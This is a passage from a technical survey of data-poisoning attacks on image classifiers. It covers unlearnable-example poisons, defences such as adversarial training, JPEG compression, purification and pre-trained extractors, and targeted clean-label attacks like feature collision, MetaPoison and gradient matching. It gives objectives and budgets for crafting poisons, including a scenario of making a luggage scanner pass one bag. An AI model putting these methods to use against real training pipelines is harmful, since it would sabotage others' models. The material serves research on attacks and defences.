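An attacker usually can't know how the victim will train. Wen and colleagues show that the hybrid version of EntF, which can combine a standard and a robust reference model, can harm victims that use standard training and victims that use adversarial training at the same time.

The hybrid attack has to produce both effects within one poison budget. PGD moves each colour value in a single direction per step, so when the two models' gradients point in opposite directions, the step follows the larger weighted gradient. A hybrid poison will therefore probably do less damage to either victim than a poison made only for that victim, unless the two models respond to different pixels.

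MI-UE avoids the trade-off because it harms both standard and adversarially trained victims with one reference model and one loss. A hybrid attack would be more useful if it came close to MI-UE's 9.95% clean accuracy under standard training while keeping EntF's effect at 8/255.

### Colour shifts outside the budget

The strongest recent result against adversarial training comes from DUNE, an attack that does not keep to the usual limit on each pixel (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*). DUNE combines two perturbations. The spatial branch changes individual pixels by up to 8/255. The colour branch adds a separate constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every image of a class.

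The paper describes DUNE as pushing images towards another class in feature space, but DUNE's loss is cross-entropy on the label three places after the true one in the class list. By the definitions used here, that makes it an output-loss attack. The spatial branch closely resembles the class-targeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues, except that it averages the gradients of five reference models saved at different stages of training. The attacker finds the colour constants by trial and error, using a gradient-free search.

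Adversarially trained ResNet-18 models had 24.96% clean accuracy when trained on data poisoned with DUNE, compared with 32.43% for SEM and 59.12% for REM in the same tests. The comparison did not include EntF or MI-UE.

| Version of DUNE | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches | 12.54% | 24.41% |
| Spatial branch only | 12.77% | 77.50% |
| Colour branch only | 20.70% | 28.96% |

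The spatial branch alone severely reduces a network's clean accuracy under standard training, but adversarial training removes most of its effect. The colour branch accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect under adversarial training.

That is the expected result if the colour shifts exceed the victim's budget. The attack limits the shifts only by penalising visible differences. One penalty starts when the signal-to-noise ratio falls below 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25 levels per colour value, three times the usual budget. Two other penalties, based on how similar the images look, may keep the actual shifts smaller. But if the shift were +20 levels for one class and −20 for another, adversarial training at 8/255 would still leave a difference of 24 levels.

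The victims' own budget may also have been below 8/255. SEM's 32.43% is close to the 29.77% that Zhu and colleagues measured at 4/255 and far from their 85.99% at 8/255. Error-minimising noise left 69.72% in the DUNE experiments, which is between Zhu and colleagues' results for 2/255 and 4/255. DUNE's figures therefore can't be compared with EntF's at equal budgets, and they provide little evidence on whether cross-entropy or a feature-space loss works better within a fixed limit.

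Tao and colleagues' bound holds for any measure of distance, so a victim could in principle extend adversarial training to colour shifts. They showed that choosing the right set of changes matters, using images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both the digit and the photograph indicate the label, but a normally trained network relies only on the digit. When Tao and colleagues let adversarial training alter the digit freely but not the photograph, a VGG-16 network learned to use the photograph and reached 91.2% accuracy with random digits, compared with 49.1% after standard training.

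*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports that when the victim combined adversarial training with random colour shifts, accuracy recovered more than with random noise alone, but the improvement was limited. Random shifts are a weak substitute for the worst-case shifts that the bound requires, as the experiments with random noise at 8/255 also showed.

### Normal accuracy with damaged robustness

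Poisoning can also reduce robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. In the ADVIN experiments, error-minimising noise lowered the victim model's clean accuracy by 12 points and its robust accuracy by 38. Some attacks are designed for this outcome, because a victim who checks only clean accuracy will not notice anything wrong.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) describes stability attacks, which make small changes to the training data so that adversarial training no longer gives robustness at test time. The attacker strengthens non-robust features so that the network relies on them again. The paper proves this failure for adversarial training with the usual perturbation budget in a simple statistical model.

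The earlier linear model shows how this can happen. After adversarial training on clean data, the classifier uses only the strong feature and correctly classifies 84% of clean test images and about 84% of those perturbed by up to 0.02. If the attacker has strengthened the weak features in the training data, clean accuracy rises to 92%, but accuracy on perturbed images falls to 49%. A victim who checked only clean accuracy would think the poisoned dataset was better.

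The victim can counter this attack with a larger adversarial-training budget. If the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to a feature's strength, training with a budget of $2\epsilon$ cancels the addition and subtracts another $\epsilon$, so the feature gets the same weight as in normal adversarial training on clean data. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* recommends a budget of at most $2\epsilon$, and in practice about $1.5\epsilon$ to $1.75\epsilon$, or 12/255 to 14/255 for a poison budget of 8/255. Larger budgets generally reduce clean accuracy, so the victim has reason to use the smallest one that works.

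Deferred poisoning has a similar effect on networks with standard training. The attacker keeps the network's loss on each image close to normal but makes it rise steeply around the image, so a slight perturbation, or even natural noise, causes errors. Training and validation accuracy look normal, and the weakness appears only after the network is in use.

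## Clean accuracy with image filtering, clean data or a pre-trained model

A victim can weaken a poison without adversarial training by filtering the images, mixing in clean ones, or starting from a pre-trained network. Attacks that would otherwise reduce a network's accuracy to chance often do little harm under these conditions.

### JPEG compression and diffusion purification

JPEG compression removes faint, fine detail, where much of a poison lies. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns and at lower quality settings.

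Little of a poison survives the rounding. If no pixel in a 64-pixel block changes by more than 8 levels, the change has a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt{64 \times 8^2} = 64$. Rewriting the block as wave patterns preserves this length, so the poison can't change the strength of any pattern by more than 64. At quality 10, the usual step for the finest brightness patterns is 255, and any strength below half a step rounds to zero. The poison can still get through where the photograph has already brought a value close to the rounding threshold, or in the coarsest patterns, whose steps are only about 50 to 80.

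Diffusion purification uses a generative model that has learned to remove noise from images. The purifier first adds random noise $z$ to the poisoned image,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z,$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. A moderate amount of noise drowns out the perturbation $\delta$ but leaves the main shapes visible. The model then removes the noise step by step and fills in detail typical of natural images. If the purifier adds too much noise, it also loses part of what the photograph shows.

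Zhu and colleagues applied both filters to poisoned CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 on the filtered images. The table gives its accuracy on clean test images.

| Poison | No filter | JPEG | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 82.71% | 89.15% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 82.78% | 86.62% |
| Neural tangent generalisation attack | 23.11% | 80.84% | 85.13% |
| REM | 22.94% | 82.59% | 86.28% |
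| SEM | 14.78% | 81.86% | 87.30% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 82.79% | 88.38% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 12.04% | 83.10% | 86.63% |
| Ren and colleagues' noise | 11.25% | 82.61% | 88.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 81.35% | 86.18% |

JPEG compression and diffusion purification both bring accuracy back above 80% for every attack in the table. With JPEG, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the filter, which lowers accuracy by 11.7 points on clean data, while MI-UE lowers it by only another 1.4. Diffusion purification lowers accuracy by 5.3 points on clean data, and MI-UE lowers it by another 3.0. Purification gives higher accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255, both with MI-UE and on clean data, but adversarial training also makes the network more robust to perturbed test images.

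The victim can lose less accuracy to JPEG by compressing less. At quality 6, accuracy stayed below 80% even without poison. At quality 10, it was 83.12% on clean data and 81.93% with MI-UE, and at quality 20 it rose to 86.57% and 85.26%. If the compression is too mild, however, some attacks work again. At quality 30, the neural tangent attack reduced accuracy to 81.50%, almost 7 points below the clean result.

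In Zhu and colleagues' results, D-VAE does at least as well as these two filters, although they name only the two filters as working against every attack. D-VAE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to separate the perturbation from the photograph. Its accuracy was 93.29% on clean data and at least 84.86% for every poison in the table.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that generative filters need complex models and a lot of additional data. A victim with enough clean images to train such a filter may have less need for the poisoned ones, although the filter's training images don't need the victim's labels.

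The comparison includes neither EntF nor error-maximising poisons. Under standard training, EntF lowers a victim's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so JPEG compression would lower it more than the poison does. Filtering EntF images would mainly help a victim who also wants adversarial training, and it might work less well than on the other attacks. EntF probably changes some of an image's real content, and a filter that preserves content could preserve those changes too. Filtering EntF images and then training on them adversarially would test this.

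### Clean images in the training set

If an attacker poisons only part of a dataset, accuracy could fall simply because the victim has fewer useful images to learn from. The right baseline is therefore a network trained on only the clean part. Poisoned images do harm if adding them lowers accuracy below this baseline. Someone protecting their photographs only needs accuracy to stay at the baseline, since the photographs then contribute nothing to it.

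Wen and colleagues list partial poisoning among the harder settings in which EntF still works. The results of their mixing experiments with adversarially trained victims are less clear when the two kinds of loss are separated. The victim's baseline accuracy, with all 50,000 images clean, was 84.88%.

| Share poisoned with EntF | Clean part alone | Clean part plus EntF images | Points lost by leaving the images out | Further points lost by including them |
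|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.66% | 81.41% | 1.22 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 73.23% | 73.56% | 11.65 | −0.33 |

With 80% of the dataset poisoned by EntF, the 40,000 poisoned images gave the victim almost no benefit but did no harm. With 20% poisoned, most of the drop in accuracy came from training on the poisoned images, so the victim would have done better to discard them, though in practice it may not know which they are.

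Entangled images seem to be less useful when a network also trains on clean ones. If 40,000 of them were as useful as entangled images are on their own, they would be equivalent to about 6,800 clean images. Adding them to 10,000 clean images should then have raised accuracy to about 77%, assuming that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of images, but the mixture reached only 73.56%. This is probably because entangled images, like those with the Bayes-error poison, interfere with what the victim learns from clean ones. The real content left in the entangled images makes up for this interference when clean images are scarce, but adds too little to do so when they are plentiful.

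The harm can be much larger under standard training, as the Bayes-error poison showed when half of CIFAR-10 was clean.

### A fixed feature extractor

Instead of training a whole network, many developers now take a feature extractor pre-trained by someone else, freeze its weights and fit only a linear head to their own labelled images. Poison in those images can't change the extractor, so clean test images keep the features they would have had without the attack, and no shortcut can form inside the extractor. The attacker can only affect the head, which has 5,130 parameters for 512 features and ten classes.

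Lu and colleagues studied how much damage an attacker can still do. They assume the attacker knows the extractor and the clean training data, and adds poisoned images without altering the existing ones. In the main experiments, the attacker adds between 1,500 (3% of CIFAR-10) and 50,000 images.

Their strongest method, gradient cancelling, begins with a bad head. The attacker takes the head trained on clean data and changes its weights by one limited gradient step that raises the loss. In the main experiment, this lowers accuracy from 89.71% to about 53%. The attacker then looks for poisoned images that would make the victim's training settle on this head. An image with feature vector $z$ and one-hot label $e$ contributes $(p-e)z^\top$ to the gradient of the head's weights, where $p$ holds the bad head's predicted probabilities. The attacker wants

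$$\sum_{\text{clean}} (p-e)\,z^\top + \sum_{\text{poison}} (p-e)\,z^\top = 0,$$

with the corresponding condition for the offsets. For a whole network, a zero gradient shows only that training could stop there. For a linear head on fixed features, the cross-entropy loss is convex, so a head with zero gradient has the lowest possible loss on the mixed data.

With 3% poison, each added image has to balance the average contribution of about 33 clean ones. Lu and colleagues first optimised the pixels directly with no limit on their values, and the attack worked well. But the images had pixel values about 100 times larger than normal and looked like noise, so even a simple check would catch them. When the images had to keep pixel values in the normal range and stay close to real photographs, most of the effect disappeared.

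### Harmful features first, images second

Lu and colleagues therefore split the problem into two steps. The attacker first treats the feature vectors as free variables and solves the equation above for a set of harmful vectors $\zeta$. This is easy, and the solutions are hardly larger than normal feature vectors. The attacker then looks for ordinary-looking images that produce the harmful vectors.

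One way to find the images is to train a decoder, a network that turns feature vectors back into pictures. The other, feature matching, starts from the clean image $x$ whose features are already closest to $\zeta$ and finds the altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|g(x')-\zeta\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is a feature-space objective like the one in feature collision, the attack on a single test image. The weight $\beta$ controls how closely $x'$ must resemble the original photograph. The attacker uses both kinds of objective here, choosing the target vectors with the head's output loss and reaching them with a feature-space distance.

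The table gives clean accuracy after the attacker adds 1,500 images. One extractor is a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels, and the other is a ResNet-50 pre-trained in a similar way on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.71% | 93.03% |
| Pixels optimised directly, no constraint | 60.17% | 53.68% |
| Pixels optimised directly, with constraints | 87.21% | 88.63% |
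| Harmful feature vectors inserted directly | 53.10% | 50.01% |
| Harmful features turned into images by a decoder | 85.49% | 87.92% |
| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.25$ | 83.41% | 71.50% |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | not reported | 85.82% |

The attack fails mainly at the step from features back to images. Inserting the harmful feature vectors directly, which a real attacker could hardly do, lowers the accuracy of the victim model that uses the CIFAR-10 extractor by 36.6 points. Images made by feature matching lower it by only 6.3 points, about a sixth as much. The decoder does worse because its connections copy detail from the original photograph, which dominates the resulting image. The features of its images were at a squared distance of about 150 from their targets.

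Loosening the constraint makes the attack more damaging but the poisoned images easier to detect. With $\beta = 0.05$, accuracy fell to 75.34%, but the images were visibly noisy and had values 5.5 times the normal size. On the ImageNet extractor, feature matching appeared far stronger even with $\beta = 0.25$, but 181 of the 1,500 images had abnormally large values. When Lu and colleagues removed those 181 images, which made up less than 0.4% of the training set, accuracy rose from 71.50% to 85.82%, showing that they had caused most of the damage.

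Labels may also cause part of the loss. The attacker computes each harmful vector for a particular label, but the finished image keeps the label of its starting photograph. For example, a vector meant to be labelled "frog" may lie among the cats. The nearest photograph may then be of a cat, and a cat-like vector labelled "cat" does little harm. Lu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. Starting only from photographs with the intended label would avoid the problem but would make the features harder to match.

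The staged attack still beats direct optimisation under constraints. On the CIFAR-10 extractor, it led by 3.8 to 6.2 points at every number of added images tested. The result was similar on a vision transformer, where feature matching caused a drop of 6.33 points after abnormal images were removed, compared with 4.28 for the direct attack. These constraints penalise squared distance from a photograph instead of imposing the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, so the figures aren't comparable with those for unlearnable examples under that limit.

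A frozen extractor also limits the damage from perturbing the whole training set. Lu and colleagues generated error-minimising noise against the frozen extractors and added it to all 50,000 images. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points with the CIFAR-10 extractor and 7.9 with the ImageNet one, about as much as with 1,500 matched images.

### Pre-trained weights that can still change

Pre-training also protects a victim that does not freeze the extractor. Lu and colleagues started from their CIFAR-10 extractor and let training change every weight. With error-minimising noise, this network reached 68.79% clean accuracy, compared with 19.93% for a network with random initial weights in Huang and colleagues' original experiment.

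In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in several other attacks. Their victim models were ResNet-18 networks pre-trained on ImageNet, with all weights trainable. Without poison, these models reached 84.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Poison | Random initial weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% |
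| Ren and colleagues' noise | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Game-theoretic noise seems to be an exception, but with a ResNet-50 it left the victim model with 71.42% clean accuracy. Li and colleagues propose the BAIT attack as a remedy.

They attribute the weakness to features the network learned in pre-training. These features connect the contents of a photograph with its label, so the network can use them to lower its loss and relies less on the poison's shortcut. As they replaced more of the pre-trained layers with random ones, clean accuracy fell steadily. With error-minimising noise, the weights of a pre-trained network also changed about as much as they did on clean data, while those of a network trained from scratch changed far less.

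The training recipe may contribute to this result. An accuracy of 84.10% is low for a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, and Li and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.001, which keeps the weights close to their initial values. The model might be more likely to learn the shortcut with more aggressive training.

Using a pre-trained reference model to generate error-minimising noise hardly strengthened the attack, which still left the victim with a clean accuracy of 59.84%. This is probably because the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero once a network recognises a frog from the image's contents, so the attacker gets little signal for building a pattern that could replace those contents.

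BAIT makes the pattern work without help from the photograph. It uses one perturbation $\delta^{(j)}$ for each class $j$. The reference model trains on correctly matched images, such as frogs with the frog perturbation and the label "frog". To improve the frog perturbation, however, the attacker adds it to images of other classes and minimises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta^{(j)};\theta),\,j\big), \qquad y \neq j .$$

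The loss is high at first because a cat does not look like a frog, so the perturbation has to become strong enough to override the cat's features. The attacker starts with the wrong classes to which the model assigns the highest probability, then uses random ones and ends with the least probable. In the published dataset, each image has its correct label and the perturbation for that class. This is an output-loss attack, closely related to error-minimising noise.

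BAIT worked about as well with weights pre-trained on other datasets as with ImageNet weights. Accuracy was 20.58% with weights from CIFAR-100 and 9.75% with weights from a dataset of house numbers. The wrong labels may not be the only reason BAIT works, because it also gives every image of a class the same perturbation, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Error-minimising noise made with a pre-trained reference model and one shared perturbation per class would be a useful control.

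BAIT also shows that JPEG compression does not succeed against every attack. At quality 20, the pre-trained victim reached 75.64% accuracy with clean data but only 27.48% with BAIT. At quality 10, accuracy with BAIT recovered to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% with clean data. MI-UE had already lost most of its effect at quality 30, though that result is for networks trained from scratch. A pattern that thousands of images share may remain useful to the network even if compression leaves only a trace of it.

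Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to the early layers of a pre-trained network. They froze different pairs of the four main blocks of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With error-minimising noise, clean accuracy was 64.93% when the first two blocks were frozen and 43.15% when the last two were. The difference was largest for autoregressive noise, at 79.27% and 12.41% respectively. Their figures for a network with no frozen layers are the same as those for training from scratch, so they do not report a pre-trained network without freezing. Their experiments therefore show where freezing matters most, but not how much of the protection comes from freezing rather than from the initial weights.

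The proposed explanation resembles the one for JPEG. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse patterns, while the poisons are relatively strong in finer ones. Early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to the coarse patterns and pass on little of the poison. In the first half of the frozen network, the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, but in networks trained from scratch on the poison, the similarity fell steadily with depth.

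To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues pre-trained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, so that these layers had to extract information about the class. Accuracy with error-minimising noise rose from 57.71% to 72.04%, and to 80.57% when the extra classifiers had more weight. This supports the explanation, but without the same networks' accuracy on clean data, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from generally better features.

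Their remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), adds a feature-space term to error-minimising noise. The term compares early-layer features of the perturbed image in the reference model with those of the clean image in a frozen, pre-trained network. The comparison uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels is active together. In the published algorithm, only the reference model trains on this term. The perturbations are still optimised using only the output loss, so the term affects them indirectly, by keeping the reference model's early layers similar to the pre-trained network's.

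When the victim used ImageNet weights with frozen early layers, its clean accuracy was 32.96% under SSC, compared with 65.19% under error-minimising noise and 50.42% under REM. A network trained from scratch reached 12.34% under SSC. Noise generated directly against the victim's own pre-trained weights gave about 28%, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the victim used different weights. SSC does not require the weights to match, and accuracy under it was 22.68% and 38.27% with weights from two other datasets.

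Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did not include EntF or MI-UE in their main comparisons. Of the poisons they did compare, Ren and colleagues' noise is the closest to a feature-space attack, and pre-training made it almost harmless. That result may not carry over to EntF, since an attack that changes real image content should pass through early layers more easily than one that adds fine patterns.

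## Attacks on a single test image

A frozen, pre-trained feature extractor limits how far an attacker can lower clean accuracy, but makes it easier to change the network's answer for one chosen image. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. The attacker can alter a few of the scanner's training images, but not the image it takes of the bag. The scanner still handles all other luggage correctly, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

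The test image under attack is the target, $x_t$. The attacker perturbs training images from the base class, the class whose label $y^*$ the target should receive, and leaves their labels alone. To have a frog classified as a ship, for example, the attacker perturbs ships. The ideal perturbations solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x_t;\theta(\delta)),\,y^*\big),$$

where $\theta(\delta)$ again stands for the victim's weights after training on the poisoned data. This is the earlier two-level problem with one image in place of all clean images, and it is still too expensive to solve directly.

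### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues replace the two-level problem with a distance in feature space. Starting from a base image $x_b$, they compute the poison

$$x' = \arg\min_x\; \|g(x)-g(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term moves the poison's features onto those of the target, and the second keeps the picture close to the base image.

A network trained on clean data would put the poison in the target's own class, because that is where its features lie. But the poison carries the base label, so retraining moves the head's boundary until the poison is on the base side. The target has almost the same features, so it ends up there too. The base class's lead over another class $c$ is the difference between their scores. Between the poison and the target, this lead can change by at most

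$$\|w_{y^*}-w_c\|\;\|g(x')-g(x_t)\| .$$

If the head classifies the poison correctly by more than this amount for every $c$, it must also give the target the base label.

In the experiment with dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues kept the extractor frozen and added one poison per attack. The attack succeeded for all 1,099 test images, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. The conditions were favourable because the head had more weights (2,048) than training images to fit (1,801). Shafahi and colleagues note that one can't generally expect a 100% success rate.

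### Surrounding the target

A collision in the reference model's feature space may not be one in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, a different group from the one behind MI-UE, therefore use several poisons and ask less of each. Their attack, Convex Polytope, places the poisons around the target. Let $v_i$ be the target's feature vector in reference model $i$, and $u_{ij}$ that of poison $j$. The attacker minimises

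$$\sum_i \frac{\big\|v_i-\sum_j c_{ij}\,u_{ij}\big\|_2^2}{\|v_i\|_2^2}, \qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_{ij}=1,$$

over both the perturbations and the weights $c_{ij}$. The objective is zero when the target is a weighted average of the poisons in every reference model.

This works because a linear head assigns a convex region of feature space to each class. If all the poisons lie in the base class's region, so does every weighted average of them. Conversely, if the target lies outside the poisons' convex hull, some linear classifier separates it from all the poisons. Surrounding the target is therefore necessary and sufficient for every linear head that fits the poisons to misclassify it.

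In tests with five poisoned ship images and a victim that trained only a new classification head, feature collision never succeeded on more than half of the target frog images, while Convex Polytope succeeded on about half or more for most networks. Feature collision also left visible traces of the target in the poisons. When Zhu and colleagues used pictures of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, parts of the fish appeared in the hook pictures.

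Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, point out a weakness in the Convex Polytope objective. It reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so the target tends to stay near the edge, and a small difference between extractors can leave it outside. Their attack gives all $k$ poisons the same weight and minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\|v_i-\bar u_i\|_2^2}{\|v_i\|_2^2}, \qquad \bar u_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_{ij},$$

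which puts the target at the mean of the poisons' features.

For a single reference model, a standard identity shows how this differs from feature collision:

$$\sum_j \|u_j-v\|^2 \;=\; k\,\|\bar u-v\|^2 \;+\; \sum_j \|u_j-\bar u\|^2 .$$

To make every poison collide with the target, the attacker has to centre the poisons on the target and also bring them all together. Bullseye Polytope drops the second requirement, which leaves more of the poison budget for the first. (Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as Convex Polytope with equal weights, but equal weights actually give the Bullseye objective.)

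The mean $\bar u$ covers only the poisons, so it is not a class centroid like those in EntF. It moves during the attack, as the attacker changes the poisons until their mean reaches the target. The centroid of the base class moves much less. In the main experiments, five of the 50 ships in the victim's training set were poisons, so even a perfect attack would move the ship centroid only about a tenth of the way to the frog.

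Aghakhani and colleagues also tried fixed but unequal weights, to check that centring the target explained the improvement. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal. Fixing the weights removes a slow step, which cut the time for 4,000 iterations from 1,002 minutes to 47. Using more poisons raised the success rate after 800 iterations from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten. Clean accuracy was 91.92% with three and 91.60% with ten.

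### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, return to the two-level problem but follow the victim's training for only two weight updates. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_0,\delta), \qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_1,\delta),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the cross-entropy on clean and poisoned images together. The attacker then changes the perturbations to lower the target's loss for the wrong label:

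$$\delta \leftarrow \delta-\rho\,\nabla_\delta L_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(f(x_t;\theta_2),\,y^*\big).$$

This gradient would be zero if the weights were fixed, but here $\theta_2$ depends on the perturbations. Unlike error-minimising and error-maximising attacks, MetaPoison uses the loss on an unaltered test image after briefly simulating training, which is closer to what the attacker wants.

The attacker simulates only two updates, whereas real training takes tens of thousands. To compensate, the attacker averages over 24 reference models at different stages of training, each of which restarts from new random weights when it reaches the end. The poisons therefore have to push the weights in a useful direction at any stage. In one test, the simulated loss fell from about 9 to about 4, but never below zero, the point at which the network would misclassify the target. Victim networks trained to the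 end on the same poisons often did misclassify it, evidently because many small pushes accumulate during training.

Huang and colleagues compared MetaPoison with feature collision in two settings. In the first, the victim started from pre-trained weights and fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-10. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images. Feature collision had reached about 60% with 50 poisons, and only after Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each one.

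In the second setting, the victim trained from random weights. With 1% of the training set poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on one pair, dogs and birds, and it never succeeded with any number of poisons. MetaPoison hardly affected the victims' overall accuracy unless the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set. The method worked poorly without a narrow target. When they used it to lower overall accuracy, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

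### The target moves without a collision

Huang and colleagues also plotted the penultimate-layer features of a fine-tuned victim before and after a successful attack with five poisons. Before fine-tuning, the poisons did not collide with the target or even lie among images of its class. Afterwards, the target had crossed the boundary into the base class. In a network trained from scratch with 50 poisons, the target moved steadily from its own class towards the base class over 200 epochs, while the network learned to separate the other images of the two classes.

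These plots show only two of the many dimensions of feature space. Projecting onto two dimensions can hide distance between points but can't create it, so the plots are good evidence that the poisons did not collide with the target at the penultimate layer.

The plots are weaker evidence of closeness. In the earlier layers of the network trained from scratch, the poisons appeared among images of the target's class, and they joined their own class only at the last layer plotted. Huang and colleagues infer that the poisons share features with the target and pull it with them toward their own class. This is plausible, but some of the overlap in the early layers could come from the projection.

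### Matching the training gradient

MetaPoison is expensive, and Geiping and colleagues put its cost at almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Their own attack, gradient matching, needs only one reference model, trained on clean data and then frozen. The simplest way to have the target misclassified would be to add it to the training set with the wrong label. The attacker can't do that, but can make the poisons change the network's weights in the same direction. Gradient matching minimises

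$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(f(x_t;\theta),y^*),\;\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)\Big).$$

The mislabelled target would produce the first gradient, and the correctly labelled poisons produce the second. Both gradients cover the weights of every layer. The attacker runs 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random starting points and keeps the best result.

If the victim takes a small training step of size $\alpha$, the target's loss for the wrong label changes by approximately

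$$-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{adv}}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{train}} .$$

The loss therefore falls whenever the angle $\varphi$ between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. For a step of finite size, the curvature of the loss also matters. If $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the gradient of $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ can change, the loss is sure to fall when

$$\alpha\Lambda < 2\cos\varphi\;\frac{\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{train}}\|} .$$

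(Geiping and colleagues state a similar condition, but with the ratio upside down, which would allow steps that overshoot.)

Their proof that training eventually reaches a stationary point of the target's loss assumes that the gradients stay aligned late in training. The attacker only aligns them for one set of weights, and $\nabla L_{\mathrm{train}}$ also includes the gradients of the clean images. The assumption held reasonably well in a test with a ResNet-18, where the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative during training on clean data.

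Gradient matching also works on large datasets. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it succeeded in 80% of attempts against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and computing the poisons took less than four GPU hours. As with MetaPoison, the poisons did not collide with the target in a victim's feature space. Their distances from the target and from the base-class centroid were distributed like those of clean images.

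Geiping and colleagues also replaced the gradient-matching objective with those of Bullseye Polytope and feature collision, but kept the single reference model and the rest of their procedure. They trained the victim models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. MetaPoison used its own full procedure.

| Success rate | 6-layer network, budget 32/255 | ResNet-18, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
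| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision objective | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

The choice of objective makes a very large difference on the ResNet-18. On the smaller network, the gap between gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope is within the standard errors of 8 to 9 points. Geiping and colleagues attribute the success of feature-space objectives on the smaller network to its shallowness, but its poison budget was also twice as large, so depth may be only part of the reason. Bullseye Polytope was also at a disadvantage because it used fewer than its usual 12 or 18 reference models.

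### Why collisions need a stable extractor

The gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights helps explain these results. As in gradient cancelling, each image contributes $(p-e)z^\top$ to this gradient. A poison that collides exactly with the target has the same feature vector $z$, so any head gives both the same probabilities $p$. Because the poison is labelled $y^*$, it contributes the same gradient as the target would with that label, whatever the head's weights. If the extractor is frozen, an exact collision therefore has the same effect as adding the target to the training set with the wrong label.

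If training also changes the feature extractor, the first few updates may make the poison's features diverge from the target's, even if their final features coincide at the start. This can happen because the gradients of the earlier layers depend on the pixels and intermediate features, which may still differ between the two images.

Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network undid the feature collision between one poisoned frog image and a target image of an aeroplane. The poison's features returned to the region of the other frogs, the target's stayed among those of the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary hardly moved. The perturbation had exploited flaws in the feature extractor's early layers, and retraining on the poison with its correct label fixed them. This took only mild retraining, from pre-trained weights with a very small learning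 rate.

To keep the poisons and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into each base image at 30% opacity before optimising the poison. Each poison then shares real content with the target, but the blending can change a colour value by up to 76 levels, far more than the usual budget of 8. In the attacks with 50 such poisons, the extractor moved the target's features into the base class, as it later did in the MetaPoison experiments, while the boundary still hardly moved.

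Convex Polytope had the same problem. The attack almost never succeeded when Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target only at the penultimate layer and the victim fine-tuned the whole network. Surrounding the target at several layers raised the success rate above 60% on every architecture that was also among the reference models. Bullseye Polytope gained more from centring when the whole network was fine-tuned than when the feature extractor was frozen. With three dropout samples averaged at each step, its success rate was 26.75 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's.

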